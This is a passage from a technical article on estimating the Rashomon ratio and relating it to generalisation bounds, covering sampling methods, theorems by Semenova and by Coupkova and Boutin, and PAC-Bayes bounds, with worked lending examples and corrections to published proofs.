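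Because N is in the denominator of the first exponent, this guarantee needs a very large dataset. In the proof, each sampled model gets a separate slice of n/N examples so that errors in the estimated risks are independent, although the theorem defines the estimate using all n examples for every model. With 1,000 models, b = 1 and ε = 0.05, each slice needs about 2,115 examples for the first bracket, raised to the power N, to reach 95%, so the lender would need about 2.1 million loans.

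The estimates need not be independent. If all the models share the same n examples, the union bound gives a probability of at most 2N·exp(−2nε²/b²) that any of the estimated risks is off by more than ε. To bring this bound down to 5%, the lender needs only 2,120 loans in total, a thousandth of the number above. The number of loans needed grows only with the logarithm of N, so even 10⁸ models need only about 4,400. The main obstacle to estimating small ratios is therefore the number of models required, not the amount of data.

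The shift from η to η ± ε can still make the theorem's bounds loose. Suppose the lender draws thresholds uniformly from −3 to 3 and uses an anchor of 0.20. The thresholds from −0.60 to 0.60 are good enough, so the true ratio is 0.20. With ε = 0.05, the theorem bounds the estimate using the ratios at anchors of 0.15 and 0.25, which are 0 and 0.31. After allowing 0.05 for the limited number of models, the lender knows only that the estimate should be at most 0.36. The estimate would probably be much closer to 0.20, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

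### Importance sampling for deep trees

Semenova and colleagues wanted ratios for trees of depth seven, which plain sampling cannot deliver. They used importance sampling, which draws models from a more convenient distribution q and corrects for the change by weighting each model:

R(F, θ) = E_q [ 1[f is in the Rashomon set] · ρ(f)/q(f) ].

E_q is the average over models drawn from q, and ρ is the reference distribution as before. The formula is exact as long as q can produce every model in the Rashomon set.

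Under q, the splits are random, as under the reference distribution, but each leaf has the correct label according to the training data instead of a random one. Every tree therefore has the same weight ρ(f)/q(f), 2.9 × 10⁻³⁹, which is the probability of drawing one particular labelling of the 128 leaves at random. The estimate is the fraction of sampled trees that are good, multiplied by this weight. Semenova and colleagues drew 250,000 trees for each fold (a division of the data into training and test parts) and averaged over ten folds for data sets with fewer than 200 examples and over five folds for the others.

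Dividing their results by the constant gives the share of sampled trees that were good. A ratio of 10⁻³⁹ corresponds to about 34% of the sample, and a ratio of 10⁻⁴⁰ to about 3.4%. They call a ratio small if it is 10⁻⁴² or less, which corresponds to at most 0.034% of the sample, or 85 of the 250,000 trees.

The method has far lower variance than plain sampling, which would almost never find a good tree. Its weights are all equal, and good trees are common in its samples. If 3.4% of 250,000 sampled trees are good, the relative standard error is about 1%. Even with only 85 good trees, it is about 11%.

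But the method changes what the estimate means, because q cannot produce every tree in the Rashomon set. A tree with a few wrong labels can still be near-optimal, especially if few examples reach those leaves. Suppose a correctly labelled tree makes two more mistakes per hundred than the best model on the lender's 10,000 loans, and 60 of its leaves contain at most five loans each. Reversing all 60 labels adds at most 300 mistakes, or three per hundred, so the tree stays within a tolerance of 0.05. Every combination of labels on those leaves therefore gives a near-optimal tree, which makes 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, trees, but sampling only correct labels counts one of them. Unless the weights correct for this, the estimate can be too low by many orders of magnitude, and by a different factor for each data set. With 116 examples, as in one of their data sets, at least 12 of the 128 leaves are empty.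 The labels of empty leaves do not affect the training error, so these leaves alone multiply the number of good trees by at least 4,096.

Semenova and colleagues also took their benchmark from outside the space of trees. They compared each tree's training error with the lowest that any of five algorithms achieved, including random forests and boosted trees. If a forest fits the training data much better than any single tree, few or no trees count as good, even if many fit almost as well as the best tree.

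The estimate is best read as the chance that a tree with random splits is near-optimal after its leaves are labelled from the data. This is a sensible measure of how easy a data set is for trees. Columns of random noise lower the ratio because random splits then land on useless columns more often.

### Collecting trained models

For neural networks, researchers usually train the same architecture many times and keep the networks that perform well. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* used pools of 100 networks that differed in their starting weights, the order of the training data, the dropout pattern, or all three. A network was in the Rashomon set if its accuracy on held-out data was within a given tolerance of the best network's in its pool. The tolerance was between 0.1 and 3 percentage points.

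The output is the share of training runs that end near the best run, not the share of the hypothesis space that performs that well. If 90 of 100 trained networks come within one point of the best, the share is 0.9. This shows that training is reliable, but the chance that random, untrained weights do as well could be astronomically small. The paper states this limitation, describing its sets as only those near-optimal models that the training procedure can reach.

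A pool of 100 networks is large enough for this narrower purpose. When the researchers resampled their pools, the median standard deviation of the estimated share fell from 0.097 with 10 networks to 0.032 with 100, and its median distance from the full-pool value fell from 0.143 to 0.012. Some of the second drop would happen anyway, because large resamples resemble the pool they come from.

*CASHomon Sets* applies the same idea to several kinds of model at once. The analyst lists the candidate types, such as linear models, trees and neural networks, along with their hyperparameters, which are the settings chosen before training. The basic procedure draws many configurations at random, trains a model with each, and accepts the models whose risk is within the tolerance of the best.

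Training every candidate is slow, so the paper introduces an algorithm called TruVaRImp that trains only some of them. It predicts the risk of the others with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a margin of uncertainty with each prediction. The cut-off is also unknown, because it depends on the best risk. Suppose the tolerance is 0.02 and the model predicts with high confidence that configuration A has a risk between 0.200 and 0.215, B between 0.250 and 0.290, and C between 0.210 and 0.260. The best risk is then between 0.200 and 0.215, so the cut-off is between 0.220 and 0.235. A must be in the set and B must be out, but C could be either, so the algorithm next trains whichever configuration would most reduce the remaining uncertainty. On nine data sets, TruVaRImp performed as well as or better than random sampling and other established search methods.

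The share of accepted configurations is not a Rashomon ratio either, because each configuration contributes one trained model, while the hypothesis space also contains models that training would never return. According to the paper, tuning hyperparameters generally reaches only part of the Rashomon set for each kind of model.

Sometimes an analyst needs only a few varied members of the set. In *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, Li, Barnard and Deng propose a sampler that returns a small number of near-optimal models whose explanations differ as much as possible. It covered at least as wide a range of explanations as exhaustive methods such as TreeFARMS, with up to about 100 times fewer models. Such a sample cannot be used to estimate a share, because it over-represents unusual models by design.

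### Measuring the volume around a trained network

Plain sampling does work for very small networks. In experiments published in 2022, Chiang and colleagues used a procedure called "Guess & Check", which draws random weights until a network's training loss falls below a threshold. The number of guesses gives a direct estimate of the anchored ratio. A ratio of one in a million requires about a million guesses on average, which limits the method to very simple tasks.

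*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* offers a method for larger networks. It starts from one trained network, the anchor, and asks how likely random starting weights are to land in the region around it where networks behave almost identically. The measure of similarity is the KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. The procedure is as follows:

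1. Choose a random direction in the space of weights.
2. Find the distance r at which the average KL divergence from the anchor reaches a cut-off, usually 0.01.
3. Repeat for about 100 directions.
4. Combine the distances into a volume, which for n weights is proportional to the average of rⁿ.

To obtain a probability, the method adds up the density of the starting-weight distribution along each line instead of using plain volume.

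This estimator is unbiased, but its estimate is almost always millions of orders of magnitude too small because of the region's shape. For example, an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions with half-axes of length 1 in half of the dimensions and 0.01 in the other half has the same volume as a ball of radius 0.1, the geometric mean of the half-axes. But the distance from its centre to its boundary in a random direction is usually only about 0.014, because the direction has components in the narrow dimensions. Volume scales with the radius to the power of 1,000, so this sevenfold difference in radius becomes a factor of about 10⁸⁵⁰ in volume. A few rare directions account for nearly all the volume, and a sample of 100 is very unlikely to contain one.

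The remedy is again importance sampling, which draws more of the directions along which the network's behaviour changes slowly and then corrects for the uneven sampling. The method can identify these directions from gradient records that the common optimiser Adam already keeps. Large overestimates are improbable, so the largest estimate is normally the most accurate. The estimates are still best treated as lower bounds, and according to the paper it is unclear how far they are from the true value.

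For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability is one in 10³⁶⁰,⁰⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰. The cut-off matters as much here as the tolerance does in ridge regression. The volume grows roughly as the cut-off to the power n/2, where n is the number of weights, so doubling the cut-off for a network with about 31 million weights multiplies the probability by about 10⁴,⁷⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰.

Comparisons between networks of the same size are more informative. The researchers trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights, one normally and one "poisoned" so that it fitted the training data but did badly on certain other images. For much of the training, the poisoned network occupied the larger region, which the researchers attribute to the poisoning initially holding back its learning on both training and new images. After about 30,000 steps, when its losses on ordinary new images and on the poisoned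 images diverged sharply, its region became the smaller of the two, as one would expect if networks that generalise well take up more of the space of weights. The volume of the Pythia region also shrank throughout training, so a larger volume can mean that a network has learned less.

This method measures the volume of one region around one network, whereas the Rashomon set contains every network with a low enough loss, anywhere in weight space. Shuffling the hidden units alone creates many separate copies of that region. The method also groups networks by how similar their predictions are, but two networks can make quite different predictions with equally low loss. The probability for one region therefore gives little information about how much larger the full ratio is.

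### A lower bound for two-layer networks

Coupkova and Boutin tried to bound the ratio from below without sampling any networks. Their networks have one hidden layer of m units with ReLU activations, which keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The first-layer weights are random with standard deviation κ, and the second-layer weights are fixed at +1 or −1. Known results show that if the network is wide enough, gradient descent finds a network with low training loss within a distance D of almost any random starting point, so low-loss networks are spread throughout the space. Each network with a loss of at most γ/2 is the centre of a ball of radius γ/2 in which every network has a loss of at most γ. Adding up the probabilities of these balls gives the lower bound.

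The figure of 10⁻¹⁰ for iris flowers comes from applying the formula to 100 flowers of two species, with four measurements each, and a network with four hidden units. The theorem does not cover this case because it requires a width of the order of n⁷ multiplied by further large factors, and n⁷ alone is 10¹⁴ for 100 flowers. It also requires κ to be well below 0.01, apart from an unspecified constant, whereas the illustration uses values from 2 to 10.

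The proof has errors too. A ball of radius γ/2 in a space of dm weights, where d is the number of measurements, has volume proportional to (γ/2)^(dm), but the printed formula has (γ/2)^(dm/2). The density of the starting weights should contain κ^(−dm), but the formula has 1/κ. One step replaces (a + D)² with the smaller quantity a² + D², which makes the bound larger when it should become smaller. The sum over the grid of balls counts the points on the axes more than once.

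The size of these errors is easy to check in the iris example, where dm is only 16. At κ = 10, the printed formula gives about 10⁻¹³, not 10⁻¹⁰. Correcting only the two exponents lowers this to about 10⁻³⁸, and every setting in the illustration then gives less than 10⁻²⁹. The remaining corrections lower the values further. The true ratio could still be large, because these values are only lower bounds. With only 16 weights, an analyst could instead estimate the ratio by drawing a few million random networks and counting the good ones.

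## Theorems that a large ratio implies a simple model that generalises

Semenova and colleagues expect a large Rashomon set to contain at least one simple model. A simple space also contains few models, so the model that scores best on the training data is less likely to have done so by luck. An analyst who found a large ratio could then infer, before any search, that a simple model can predict almost as well as the best complex one. This would be useful because finding the best sparse decision tree, or the best linear model with whole-number weights, is generally NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Theorems 5 to 7 of the 2022 paper make the argument precise.

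### One simple model in the true Rashomon set

Suppose the rich space F₂ contains the simple space F₁. For the lender, F₁ could be the 1,000 rules with a single cut-off, and F₂ could be the roughly 6 × 10⁴⁹ decision trees of depth at most four that split on the same cut-offs.

Theorem 5 applies when both spaces are finite, the loss lies between 0 and b, and F₁ contains at least one member of the true Rashomon set of F₂ with tolerance γ. Call this member f̃₁. Nobody needs to know which model it is. Let f₂* be the model in F₂ with the lowest true risk, and f̂₁ the model in F₁ with the lowest empirical risk. For any small probability of failure ε, the theorem gives, with probability at least 1 − ε,

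L(f₂*) − b·√( (ln|F₁| + ln(2/ε)) / 2n ) ≤ L̂(f̂₁) ≤ L(f₂*) + γ + b·√( ln(1/ε) / 2n ).

The right-hand inequality takes three steps:

1. Since f̃₁ is in the true Rashomon set, L(f̃₁) ≤ L(f₂*) + γ.
2. The training data played no part in singling out f̃₁, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it as to any fixed model. With probability at least 1 − ε, its empirical risk exceeds its true risk by at most b·√(ln(1/ε)/2n).
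3. No model in F₁ has a lower empirical risk than f̂₁, so L̂(f̂₁) ≤ L̂(f̃₁).

The left-hand inequality needs the union bound, because the data do determine f̂₁:

1. With high probability, every model in F₁ has a true risk at most b·√((ln|F₁| + ln(2/ε))/2n) above its empirical risk. This includes f̂₁.
2. Since f̂₁ also belongs to F₂, its true risk is at least L(f₂*).

The proof establishes each side separately, but the theorem states that both hold together. The left side can fail with probability up to ε/2 and the right side with probability up to ε, so both hold with probability at least 1 − 3ε/2. Replacing ln(1/ε) with ln(2/ε) on the right gives the stated 1 − ε.

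Suppose the best tree has a true risk of 0.25 and at least one single-cut-off rule has a true risk of 0.27 or less, so γ = 0.02. With 10,000 loans and ε = 0.05, the best-scoring rule should have a training error between 0.227 and 0.282.

The inequality compares the training loss of one model with the true risk of another, but the lender wants to know the true risk of the rule it is about to use. By the union bound used in the proof, the true risk of f̂₁ is at most 0.023 above its training error, so it is at most 0.305. The same reasoning applied to the best-scoring of all 6 × 10⁴⁹ trees gives a limit of 0.339, because the union bound for so many trees is 0.077. The simple space therefore has the better guarantee as long as γ is below about 0.054. The tree could still be the better model, since both figures are only upper limits.

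Theorem 5 requires only one simple model in the Rashomon set, and its guarantee comes from the small number of models in F₁. The Rashomon ratio does not appear in the theorem.

### Drawing the simple space at random

To bring in the ratio, Semenova and colleagues suppose that F₁ is a uniform random sample from F₂, chosen before anyone sees the data. Let R be the true Rashomon ratio of F₂ at tolerance γ. One random draw misses the Rashomon set with probability 1 − R, so |F₁| independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − R)^|F₁|. This is at most ε if

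R ≥ 1 − ε^(1/|F₁|).

Drawing without replacement can only raise the chance of success, because every miss removes a bad model from the pool. Theorem 6 combines this condition with Theorem 5. The draw of models and the draw of data each succeed with probability 1 − ε, so the bound holds with probability (1 − ε)². For an overall probability of 99%, ε is about 0.005, which gives the published thresholds below.

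| Models in F₁ | Ratio needed (2022 paper) | Ratio needed (2019 preprint) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.53% | 0.000005026% |
| 10,000 | 0.053% | 0.0000005026% |
| 100,000 | 0.0053% | 0.00000005026% |

The 2019 preprint states the same formula, but its much smaller figures do not follow from it. Substituting 1 − ε for ε and adding a stray per cent sign reproduces them. With a ratio of 0.000005026%, 1,000 random draws would include a good model only about once in 20,000 attempts. Another table in the preprint, based on the exact probability for draws without replacement, agrees with the later paper. For example, if F₂ has 100,000 models and the ratio is 0.5%, F₁ needs 1,051 models.

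The published thresholds amount to a rule of thumb that the ratio times the number of simple models should be at least 5.3. F₁ is then large enough to contain about five good models on average, so it very rarely contains none.

In the earlier example of two lenders with fifty loans each, the second lender has 400 good rules out of 1,000. If it picks eleven rules at random, the probability that all of them are bad is less than 0.4%. Choosing among eleven rules instead of 1,000 lowers the union bound from 0.33 to 0.25, in exchange for a tolerance of 0.01. The first lender has only one good rule and would have to keep 997 of its 1,000 rules to be as sure of including a good one, so its bound barely improves.

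Even a tiny ratio can be useful in theory, because the formula requires about 5.3/R random models and the union bound depends only on the logarithm of that number, which is about ln(1/R) + 1.7. With a ratio of 10⁻³⁹, F₁ needs about 5 × 10³⁹ trees, and the logarithm is 91. For all full trees of depth seven with 20 yes-or-no features, the logarithm is more than 430. With 10,000 loans, using F₁ instead of all these trees lowers the bound on the gap from 0.15 to 0.07. No lender can search that many trees, but the number of models in F₂ matters less than the share of good ones. PAC-Bayes bounds, which weigh models by a reference distribution instead of counting them, contain the same ln(1/R) term and need no random draw.

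### Smooth losses and nearby simple models

Theorem 7 uses the empirical Rashomon set, which an analyst can at least explore, and does not rely on the random draw. It requires a measure of distance between two models, such as the largest difference between their predictions, and has two conditions.

The loss must be K-Lipschitz, which means that if two models are a distance d apart, their losses on any example differ by at most K·d. Absolute error satisfies this with K = 1 when the distance between two models is the largest difference between their predictions. Every model in the Rashomon set must also be within a distance δ of some model in the simple space.

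The conclusion involves a packing number, which is the largest number of models one can pick from a set so that every two are more than a given distance apart. In the lender's market with normally distributed scores, the thresholds within 0.05 of the best run from −0.67 to 0.67. At most seven thresholds more than 0.2 apart fit in this interval, so the packing number at a distance of 0.2 is seven.

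Let B be the packing number of the empirical Rashomon set of F₂ at a distance of 2δ. According to Theorem 7, the set contains at least B simple models. With probability above 1 − ε, the generalisation gap of each is at most

2K·Rₙ(F₁) + b·√( ln(2/ε) / 2n ),

where Rₙ(F₁) is the Rademacher complexity of F₁, a measure of how well its models can match random labels on n examples. This part is a standard result.

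Suppose B members of the Rashomon set are all more than 2δ apart. Each has a simple model within δ, and no two can share one, because they would then be at most 2δ apart. There are therefore at least B different simple models. If the lender allows only multiples of 0.2 as thresholds, every threshold is within 0.1 of an allowed one, and the number of allowed thresholds from −0.6 to 0.6 is seven, equal to the packing number.

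The proof in the paper's appendix then concludes that these simple models are in the Rashomon set, but it shows only that they are close to it. A simple model within δ of a member can have an empirical risk up to Kδ higher, so it is certain to be in the set only if the tolerance is increased from θ to θ + Kδ.

An example shows that the theorem is false as printed. Suppose the lender predicts that every borrower will repay the same share of their loan, and measures loss as absolute error. All past borrowers repaid exactly half. At a tolerance of 0.01, the Rashomon set contains the predictions from 0.49 to 0.51. If the only simple predictions are 0.48 and 0.52, every member of the set has a simple one within 0.02. The packing number at a distance of 0.04 is 1, so the theorem implies that the set contains at least one simple model. But both simple models have a loss of 0.02, so they fall outside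 the set. They would be inside it at a tolerance of 0.03.

The theorem is easy to repair, either by stating the conclusion for the tolerance θ + Kδ or by keeping θ and using the packing number of the smaller Rashomon set with tolerance θ − Kδ, provided that θ − Kδ is not negative. Semenova's doctoral dissertation, *In Pursuit of Simplicity* (2024), repeats the theorem and its proof without either change.

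After the repair, a simple and accurate model exists however small the Rashomon set is. The set always contains the empirical risk minimiser f̂, so its packing number is at least 1. If f̂ has a simple neighbour within δ, that neighbour's empirical risk is at most Kδ above the minimum. The existence of this model follows from the cover and the smooth loss, and a larger Rashomon set only increases the number of such models.

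Semenova illustrates what happens when either condition fails. Without a cover, the simple models may all be in one part of F₂, far from the good models. Without smoothness, there may be simple models arbitrarily close to every good model, without any simple model being good.

A cover is a strong requirement. To show that it is realistic, Semenova and colleagues list results from approximation theory, which studies how closely one kind of function can match another. For example, a function that takes N different values can match any function with values between 0 and 1 to within 1/(2N), so ten values are enough for an error of 0.05. But the regions on which it takes these values can have any shape, whereas a decision tree can only cut the data into boxes. Another result concerns smooth functions of d features and a partition into N pieces that is fixed in advance. The error then shrinks in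 proportion to N^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2ᵈ times as many pieces. For the lender's ten facts, that is 1,024 times as many, and a tree with that many leaves is hardly simple.

The Lipschitz condition also fits classification badly. If distance is the average difference in predictions, two trees that disagree about one applicant in a thousand are 0.001 apart, but their losses on that applicant differ by 1, so K must be at least 1,000. Rarer disagreements require a larger K. If distance is the largest difference in predictions, any two trees that ever disagree are 1 apart, so a simple tree is near another tree only if the two make identical predictions everywhere.

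A weaker condition is enough for membership in the Rashomon set, because membership depends only on the average training loss. If the distance between two trees is the share of training examples on which they disagree, their empirical risks differ by at most that distance. A simple tree that disagrees with a near-optimal one on 2% of the examples is therefore in the set if the tolerance is increased by 0.02. The analyst still has to know that such a simple tree exists.

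The 2019 preprint has a further theorem about the complex models themselves. Under the same two conditions, every model in the empirical Rashomon set of F₂ has a generalisation gap of at most

2K·(δ + Rₙ(F₁)) + b·√( ln(2/ε) / 2n ).

This holds because replacing a complex model by its simple neighbour changes the true and empirical risks by at most Kδ each, and the simple neighbour has a small gap between the two. Of all these results, this one comes closest to explaining why good complex models generalise. It depends on all the near-optimal models resembling simple ones, and the ratio plays no role.

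### Infinite spaces and random projections

Theorems 5 and 6 count models, so they don't cover the thresholds on a line or the weights of a network. Coupkova and Boutin extend both. Their Theorem 2 has the same form as Theorem 5 and the same right-hand side, which involves only one fixed model. On the left, the union bound gives way to a term that is finite for many infinite spaces. If F₁ has VC dimension d, the term is

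b·√( [ d·(ln(2n/d) + 1) + ln(4/ε) ] / n ).

For a loss that counts mistakes, it can instead be √( (8/n)·ln(4m(2n)/ε) ), where the growth function m(2n) is the largest number of different prediction patterns that F₁ can produce on 2n examples. Rules that predict default above a threshold have VC dimension 1. With 10,000 loans and ε = 0.05, the VC version gives 0.039 for these rules and the growth-function version gives 0.107, compared with 0.023 for the 1,000 rules in the finite case.

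Theorem 3 in the same paper generalises the random draw. The analyst draws the models of F₁ independently from the reference distribution ρ and measures the ratio with the same ρ. The chance that all of them miss is again (1 − R)^|F₁|, so a good model is present with probability at least 1 − ε if the number of draws is at least

ln ε / ln(1 − R).

Coupkova and Boutin mistakenly write the ratio in this theorem with the condition L(f) ≤ γ, which defines the anchored set, whereas Theorem 2 needs a risk within γ of the best. The theorem still holds as printed because the anchored set with anchor γ lies inside the Rashomon set with tolerance γ. But it would be useless for the lender, whose best threshold has an error rate of 15.9%, so the anchored ratio at γ = 0.05 is zero.

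In this setting the dependence on the reference distribution ρ is no longer a defect, since ρ describes how the analyst actually draws the models. For a 99% chance of drawing at least one threshold within 0.05 of the best, the lender needs 5 draws from the interval −1 to 1, 10 from the circle, 19 from −3 to 3, and 67 from −10 to 10. For draws from −3 to 3, the number rises to about 44 at a tolerance of 0.01 and falls to 12 at a tolerance of 0.10.

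Coupkova and Boutin apply the theorem to two normal classes with a standard deviation of 1 and means 5 apart. About 58% of their 1,000 random rules had an error rate within 0.05 of the best. Subtracting 0.05 for sampling error gives a ratio of at least 0.53, so the probability that at least one of seven random rules is within 0.05 of the best is about 97%. This tolerance is large, because the best rule misclassifies only 0.6% of cases and a rule that is 0.05 worse makes about nine times as many mistakes.

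Their main application is thresholding after random projection, a method for classifying data with many features:

1. Draw N random directions.
2. Project the data onto each direction, which turns every example into a single number.
3. For each direction, find the threshold that makes the fewest training errors.
4. Keep the best of the N resulting classifiers.

The thresholds in step 3 depend on the data, so the method does not choose from a random sample of linear classifiers. Coupkova and Boutin solve this problem by letting F₁ contain every threshold for each of the N directions. If the analyst also drew one threshold at random for each direction, the result would be N independent random classifiers, all in F₁. If one of them is in the Rashomon set of all linear classifiers, F₁ contains a good model and Theorem 2 applies.

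On 2n examples, the thresholds for one direction produce at most 4n patterns, counting both ways of labelling the two sides, so the growth function for N directions is at most 4nN. The method's training error is therefore at least the lowest true risk of any linear classifier minus √( (8/n)·ln(16nN/ε) ), and at most that risk plus γ + √( ln(1/ε)/2n ).

In two dimensions with class means 2 apart, Coupkova and Boutin estimate a ratio of 0.181 at a tolerance of 0.05, so 24 random directions give a 99% chance of success. The method needs fewer, because it optimises the threshold instead of drawing it at random. A direction is good enough if its best threshold is within 0.05 of the overall best, which holds for directions within about 36 degrees of the line through the two means. These make up 40% of all directions, so ten random directions give the same 99% chance.

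The guarantee is still loose. With 10,000 examples, 24 directions and ε = 0.05, the left-hand margin is 0.12. Adding up the terms as for the lender's rules gives a true risk of at most 0.34, when the best possible is 0.16. More attractively, the number of dimensions affects the guarantee only through the ratio. A ratio of 0.001, one of their estimates for ten dimensions, requires about 4,600 directions but raises the margin only to 0.14, so extra dimensions mostly add computing time.

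Coupkova and Boutin also apply the theorem to their small network for iris flowers. With a ratio of 0.5 × 10⁻⁸, they find that 4.6 × 10⁸ random networks include one with a training loss of at most 0.11, with a probability of 90%. They note that Theorem 2 does not apply because this ratio is empirical and anchored, so the result concerns only the training data. The number of networks is also far too low to guarantee that probability, because the exponents in their lower bound on the ratio are wrong. With the correct exponents, the bound is below 10⁻²⁹ and the required number of networks is above 2 × 10²⁹.

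### Simple models are not random draws

Coupkova and Boutin describe a procedure that draws models at random, and the ratio is exactly the right quantity for it. Semenova and colleagues want to draw conclusions about scoring systems, sparse trees and other models that people find simple. They concede that nobody would choose such a space by random sampling, but respond that random sampling spreads F₁ fairly evenly through F₂, which arguably resembles the way some simple spaces sit inside complex ones.

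A simple space can contain no good model even when the Rashomon ratio is large. Suppose the second lender wants to ask applicants only for their income, so its simple space is the 100 rules that use income. If these were a random sample from the 1,000 rules, 400 of which are good, the chance that all 100 were bad would be about 6 × 10⁻²³. But rules with neighbouring cut-offs on the same fact perform similarly, so good rules cluster. If the 400 good rules all use facts other than income, such as existing debt, every income rule is bad even though the ratio is 40%.

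The ridge regression ellipse is another case, with whole-number weights as the simple models. With half-axes of 0.1 and 0.5, the Rashomon ratio was 0.0016. If the second feature varies less, so that its half-axis is 2.5, the ratio is five times as large. But if the ellipse is centred at a first weight of 0.5, that weight can only lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so the set contains no pair of whole numbers. The ellipse is certain to contain a whole-number model, wherever it is centred, only if it is wide enough in every direction, and a large volume does not guarantee that.

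The converse also fails, because a simple model can generalise well even when the ratio is small. The first lender has one good rule among 1,000, for a ratio of 0.1%. If that rule uses income, the simple space contains the best model. This case is realistic, because people often choose the features and forms of simple models for good reasons, and a simple space built by an expert may have a much larger share of good models than a random one.

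Semenova and colleagues interpret their threshold to mean that if 0.0053% of the complex models are good and there are at least 100,000 simple ones, the chance of finding an accurate and simple model is over 99%. That probability depends entirely on drawing the simple models at random. A fixed simple space either contains a good model for a fixed data source or it doesn't, and without some reason to treat the simple models as typical, we can't use the ratio to work out how likely the space is to contain one.

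The analyst also can't check the condition, because the true Rashomon set is unknown, as Semenova and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that the possibility of a large set may still "embolden the practitioner" to try the simple space, and they propose similar performance across several standard algorithms as an easily checked sign of a large set.

Once the lender has trained both a simple and a complex model, it no longer needs the theorems, because it can compare the two models on loans it has set aside. If they disagree on 10% of 2,000 such loans, the measured difference in their error rates is accurate to within about 0.014 at 95% confidence. This is much tighter than any of the bounds above and requires no assumption about how simple models are spread. The theorems could be useful only earlier, when the lender is deciding whether an expensive search for a simple model is worthwhile,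 but their main assumption is untested at that point.

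## How the ratio enters a generalisation bound

Theorem 6 connects the Rashomon ratio to generalisation through a random draw of simple models, which no analyst would make in practice. PAC-Bayes bounds connect the two directly. They limit the average risk over a distribution of models instead of the risk of a single model, and the limit is looser the further that distribution is from the reference distribution. When the distribution covers only the good models, the Rashomon ratio determines that distance.

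### A bound on the average good model

Suppose that losses lie between 0 and 1. Let A be the empirical anchored set, which contains every model with a training loss of at most η, and let R be its ratio under the reference distribution ρ. An analyst who draws models from ρ and throws away every draw outside A is sampling from a new distribution, Q. Inside A, Q gives each model 1/R times the weight that ρ gives it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from ρ is the average logarithm of that factor over models drawn from Q. The factor is 1/R for all of them, so

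KL(Q, ρ) = ln(1/R).

In *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, Maurer interprets this divergence as the information gained in specialising from one distribution to the other. For example, learning that a model is in a set with a ratio of 1/8 provides three bits of information.

Write L̂(Q) and L(Q) for the average empirical and true risks of models drawn from Q. Maurer's version of the bound, which researchers still use in work such as *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026), implies that with probability at least 1 − δ,

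kl(L̂(Q), L(Q)) ≤ [ ln(1/R) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n.

Here kl(q, p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) measures how far apart two error rates are. It is at least 2(p − q)², a fact called Pinsker's inequality, so

L(Q) − L̂(Q) ≤ √( [ ln(1/R) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / 2n ).

For a restricted distribution like Q, the proof is short:

1. Fix one model before seeing the data. Maurer's inequality implies that the quantity exp(n·kl(L̂, L)) for this model has an expected value of at most 2√n over random training sets.
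2. The data play no part in the choice of ρ, so the average of this quantity over models drawn from ρ also has an expected value of at most 2√n. By Markov's inequality, the average exceeds 2√n/δ with probability at most δ.
3. The quantity is never negative and the models in A have a total weight of R. Its average over A alone is therefore at most 1/R times its average over all models, or 2√n/(δR).
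4. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that both the exponential function and kl are convex, gives the bound.

Because the first two steps do not involve A, the analyst can choose the anchor after seeing the data. Setting it to the lowest training loss plus θ, for instance, makes A the ordinary empirical Rashomon set. Only ρ has to be fixed in advance, so a lender loses the guarantee if it sees the loans and then narrows its range of thresholds to raise the ratio.

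The table shows the resulting limits for δ = 0.05. The last two columns are for η = 0, where every model in the set fits the training data perfectly. Then kl(0, p) = −ln(1 − p), and the first form of the bound is much tighter than the second.

| Ratio | Gap, 1,000 examples | Gap, 10,000 examples | True risk if η = 0, 1,000 examples | True risk if η = 0, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.021 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
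| 0.01 | 0.077 | 0.025 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.102 | 0.033 | 0.021 | 0.002 |
| 10⁻³⁹ | 0.220 | 0.070 | 0.092 | 0.010 |

Between the second row and the last, the ratio falls by 37 orders of magnitude, but the limit on the gap does not quite triple. The logarithm also makes the arbitrary choice of ρ matter much less. The lender's five ways of setting a threshold gave ratios from 0.07 to 0.67, but with 10,000 loans the limit on the gap varies only from 0.023 to 0.021.

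This bound distinguishes between the two lenders with fifty loans each, whereas the union bound gave 0.33 for both. If their empirical ratios equal their true ones, this bound gives 0.26 for the lender with 400 good rules out of 1,000 and 0.35 for the lender with a single good rule.

Theorem 6 depends on the ratio through the same logarithm. With a ratio of 10⁻³⁹, 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, Theorem 6 gives a margin of 0.070 for the best-scoring simple model, and the PAC-Bayes limit for the average member of the Rashomon set is 0.071. The random draw therefore does not change how the ratio affects the bound.

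### What the bound leaves out

The guarantee covers an average over the set, whereas an analyst deploys one model. Alquier gives a version for a single model drawn at random from Q. For any λ > 0 that the analyst fixes in advance, the drawn model satisfies

L(f) ≤ L̂(f) + λ/8n + [ ln(1/R) + ln(1/δ) ] / λ

with probability at least 1 − δ over both the data and the draw. With a ratio of 0.01, 1,000 examples and λ = 247, the gap is at most 0.062.

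Learning algorithms do not draw models from the Rashomon set at random, however. Suppose that an algorithm only returns models from a part that makes up a billionth of the set. The bound also applies to the average over that part, but with a ratio a billion times smaller, which adds ln 10⁹, or 20.7, to the numerator. With a ratio of 0.01 and 1,000 examples, the limit rises from 0.077 to 0.127. A single point in a continuous space has a share of zero, so the bound gives no limit for one particular trained model.

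A small gap can also occur when predictions are useless. With 10,000 loans, all the coin-flip lender's rules are very probably within 0.05 of the best on the training data. The ratio is then 1 and the gap is at most about 0.02, but the rules are no better than chance. An anchored set with a low anchor avoids this problem, because its average true risk is at most η plus the gap.

If the model space is rich and the anchor is zero, noise has the opposite effect. Suppose the n labels are coin flips. Each model matches one of the 2ⁿ possible labellings, so the share of models that fit the labels perfectly is 2⁻ⁿ on average. Then ln(1/R) is typically about 0.69n or more, and the limit on the true risk is at least 1 − e^(−0.69), or one half. This is the error rate of random guessing, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee for models that have only memorised the labels.

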